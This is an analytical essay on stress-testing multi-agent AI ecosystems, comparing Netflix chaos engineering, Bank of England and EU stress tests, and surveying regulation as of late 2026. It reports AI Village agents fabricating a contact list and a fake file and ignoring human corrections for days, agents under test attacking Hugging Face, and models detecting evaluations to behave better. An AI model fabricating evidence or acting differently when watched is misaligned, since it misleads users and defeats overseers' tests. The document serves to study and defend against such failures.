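Netflix runs its streaming service on Amazon's cloud, where any server can fail without warning. Around 2010, its engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to fix problems. They later added Chaos Kong, a larger exercise that simulates the loss of a whole cloud region by moving that region's viewers to other regions. Engineers now call this practice chaos engineering.

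Netflix judges a failure exercise mainly by how many videos people start each second. That number follows a predictable daily pattern, so an unexpected drop suggests viewers are noticing the failure. In September 2015, a real fault disrupted Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia, and Netflix moved its viewers elsewhere, as it had practised.

Critics object that these exercises expose paying customers to failures they never agreed to. Netflix responded by limiting many experiments to a small share of its traffic and stopping them automatically if viewing suffers. Causing failures at random is also a slow way to find dangerous combinations of faults. A film that doesn't start is a much smaller problem than a wrong insurance payment, which the customer may spend before anyone notices.

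### Six requirements, and what exists for agents

The precedents differ in method but have much the same parts.

| Requirement | Bank of England | EU staged attacks | Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of dependencies | Firms' exposures to markets and to one another | Critical functions and the systems behind them | Which services call which |
| Severe but plausible shock | Market movements near historical extremes | Methods of likely attackers | Loss of a server or region |
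| Reactions beyond the first | A second round with a worse scenario | Defenders respond and testers adapt | Live software and viewers react |
| Limit on real harm | Entirely hypothetical | Control team can call a halt | Small experiments and automatic stops |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Questions, but no pass mark | Agreed targets, but no pass mark | Normal rate of video starts |
| Duty to act | Authorities set next steps for themselves | Firm must plan repairs | Company's own choice |

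Of the six, the map is the most advanced for agents, at least for public software. Jia and colleagues' graph of 1.43 million skills shows which components many others depend on, but it cannot show which companies' agents exchange messages. Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to chart how information flows between its own agents and to check which share a model, training data or prompts. They also suggest that organisations jointly map the data that crosses their boundaries. No group of companies appears to have published a joint map of its agents.

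A severe but plausible shock is harder to choose for agents than for markets. The Bank could compare its scenario with more than 20 years of prices, but there is no similar record of agent failures. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly capture dramatic cases, while the subtler failures that companies find internally go unreported. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide a few detailed examples. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from the Bank's deputy governor to MPs, mentions two severe but plausible AI scenarios from a group of authorities and financial firms. In both, attackers use new AI technology against a firm, so neither scenario covers the failure of a firm's own agents.

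Some failures appear only after agents have reacted to one another for a long time. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a convincing name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A test that stopped after the first exchange would have recorded the false statement and the empty file but missed the long search that followed.

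Reactions can also reverse the original shock and start another. In a hypothetical example from the same report, one insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price in response to the surge, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest company, which then does the same. Researchers have simulated some effects of this kind. In GovSim, groups of language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery, and in most rounds they quickly used it up although a sustainable strategy was available. Breeden writes that the Bank is working with international counterparts to simulate when trading agents might all act alike. For financial firms, the Bank collected the reactions of many real organisations and fed them back into the scenario, but no published exercise appears to have done this for agents.

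The usual way to limit harm is to keep the agents in a sandbox. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents that can do very little, then adding more agents and abilities as confidence in the safeguards grows. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were themselves taking a test, so a sandbox alone may not be enough. An exercise across several companies would also need someone with the authority to stop it. Reid and colleagues find that no single operator has that authority when real failures spread through shared infrastructure, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting everyone else's business.

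Some criteria exist for individual systems, such as the recovery times AWS advises its customers to set, but nobody seems to have published a threshold for a whole ecosystem, such as how many companies a failure may reach before the test counts as failed. Reid and colleagues describe a way to test the people who supervise agents. The organisation slips known errors into the queue of actions awaiting approval and counts how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. If the errors come from past cases, it can first have people review them without time pressure to establish the right answers. In the claims chain, this test might show that staff spot a misplaced decimal point on a quiet day but miss it after a storm.

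The duty to act is the weakest part. A marketplace could write this duty into its terms. Reid and colleagues suggest that such agreements should require members to take part in joint tests and report incidents to one another, but they give no example of a marketplace that already does this for agents.

### Who could run the test?

Under singular governance, the organisation that runs all the agents can test them together. The insurer could put its reader, researcher and decision agent in a copy of the claims system and watch them over many rounds. This would still be difficult because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and each situation needs repeated runs. Reid and colleagues conclude that current methods rely on simplified simulations, which leave a wide gap between what happens in testing and in use.

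In a 2025 report that covers only agents under a single organisation, Reid and colleagues suggest narrowing this gap by combining several kinds of evidence. An organisation would compare simulations with observations of the real system, measure both against a suitable baseline, and have testers look for hidden weaknesses. They describe the aim as validity, which includes whether a test measures what it claims to, gives consistent results and matches what happens in the real world.

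Under federated governance, no participant can test the whole system alone, because it can't inspect the others' agents or run them in its own sandbox. The body that sets the common rules is best placed to organise a test. It could provide a shared environment, require every member to enter its agents, and share the results with all members. The members could also place a deliberately compromised agent in the group to see how far its influence spreads. According to Reid and colleagues, several projects are developing environments where agents from different organisations can compete and collaborate.

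Without a shared environment, a company can build stand-ins for the other agents, perhaps by running extra copies of its own agent. This is easier to arrange but less informative, because stand-ins that all share the insurer's goals would not show what happens when a supplier's agent bargains hard or several sellers' agents keep prices high.

In open environments, an organisation doesn't know which other agents its own agents will meet. It can test its own agents against a skilled attacker and check whether they stay within their permissions. It can't establish that an unknown agent is harmless, because that agent may hide what it can do, and no practical number of tests can prove that it lacks an ability.

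Reid and colleagues also identify several risks that no existing organisation can deal with alone:

| Risk | Why it falls to no one |
|---|---|
| A failure that spreads across platforms | Each operator can stop only its own part |
| Agents whose owner nobody can identify | No body can issue or withdraw identities for all agents |
| A few agents gaining control of shared infrastructure | No platform can see the whole population |
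| Harm from many individually reasonable actions | No single agent or company is clearly responsible |
| Failures that companies find internally | Reputation discourages reporting, and nobody collects them |

A stress test might reveal such risks, but it would not create an organisation able to fix them. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites need for secure connections, as a model for agent identities. They found no equivalent for agents and no organisation that had taken on creating one.

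### Objections to testing a whole ecosystem

A map of an agent ecosystem may be out of date as soon as someone finishes it. Agents can install components while they run, and other agents increasingly write those components. Reid and colleagues cite a study from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The Bank of England faced a milder version of this problem with the hedge funds in its exercise. It argued that the exercise's lasting value was what it learned about firms' behaviour, and it plans to update the findings as the financial system changes. An old map of agents could similarly remain useful if the most popular components stay popular, though it would miss a new marketplace or a sudden change of model. Reid and colleagues recommend updating tests regularly and comparing an agent's behaviour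 with its own past behaviour, which shows whether the agent has changed even if its surroundings have too.

Companies may also refuse to share the map, since it would reveal their suppliers to competitors and their weak points to attackers. But the Bank persuaded around 50 firms to hand over sensitive information, and it published mostly combined figures. Some cooperation needs even less disclosure. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Both examples come from finance, where firms are used to supervision and already have trusted bodies in common. A software startup and an anonymous publisher of skills have neither, so the objection is much stronger outside regulated industries.

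Simulated agents may also behave differently from deployed ones. A few instructions, tools or memories can change what an agent does, and a stand-in will not have all of them. The Bank's exercise had a similar weakness because firms could only predict how they would act in a crisis. With agents, a company can run the actual agent in a test and repeat the test from the same starting point, which is impossible with a bank's staff. This works only if the owners of the other agents agree to include them. Otherwise, the test has to rely on less accurate stand-ins.

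Models might recognise a test and behave better than usual. Threat-led tests avoid this problem by not telling human defenders that a test is under way, but a model may be able to infer from its surroundings that the companies or money in a sandbox are not real. Reid and colleagues describe a check in which testers give an agent the same task several times and change only what they tell it about the situation, for example that this is an evaluation or that nobody is monitoring it. If its behaviour changes, results from ordinary tests are unreliable. If it doesn't, the agent may be consistent, or it may have recognised every version as a test. Limited experiments on live services, like those at Netflix, would be more convincing, but they would expose real customers to failures.

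The most serious objection to a stress test is that passing it could create false confidence. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the EU's stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. False confidence is more likely when cascades are rare, because even a long series of clean runs can miss them. The Bank of England did not give firms a pass mark and said its results were not a forecast. People testing agents could do the same and report which failures spread, how far and under what conditions. Those results would be harder to turn into a certificate, but companies and regulators often want a simple answer about whether a system can be deployed.

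### What regulators and standards bodies had asked for by late 2026

British MPs made the most direct request. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems might trigger (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). The committee found that neither authority ran such tests for cyberattacks or markets (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

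The Bank denied taking a "wait and see" approach. In the April letter, Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had found no sign that firms were using agents in a way that threatened the whole system. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

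In June, the Bank of England's Breeden warned that trading agents could make markets more volatile if they reacted in unison, and that they might need new regulation (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). By July the Bank was exploring ways to cut off trading in an emergency (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). In October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

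In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience test would include threats from advanced AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) says the test will focus on how firms respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption. The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate if several such incidents happened at once. These plans meet part of the MPs' request but mainly treat AI as a threat from outside. The same month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports. That risk is closer to an ecosystem failure, and the Bank has not announced a test of it that involves firms' own agents.

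The UK also has a law for supervising technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. It could bring a model provider under the Bank's oversight, but only after the Treasury designates the provider as a critical third party. The MPs wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. The Treasury had not yet designated any when Breeden replied in April.

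The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to report serious incidents. Its preamble mentions the risk that one event could start a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. The Act also requires high-risk AI systems to withstand errors arising from their interaction with people or other systems, but that requirement had not begun to apply by late 2026. The Act's testing duties concern individual models and systems, so they do not require companies to test their connected agents together. The EU's rules on staged attacks may go further in practice, because testers could include agents that a bank uses to run a critical function such as payments, and a pooled test could cover a supplier that several banks share.

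The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Reid and colleagues cite the playbook for NIST's AI risk management framework to support their advice to inject faults into groups of agents. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. Neither the playbook nor the request requires a company to test its agents alongside anyone else's.
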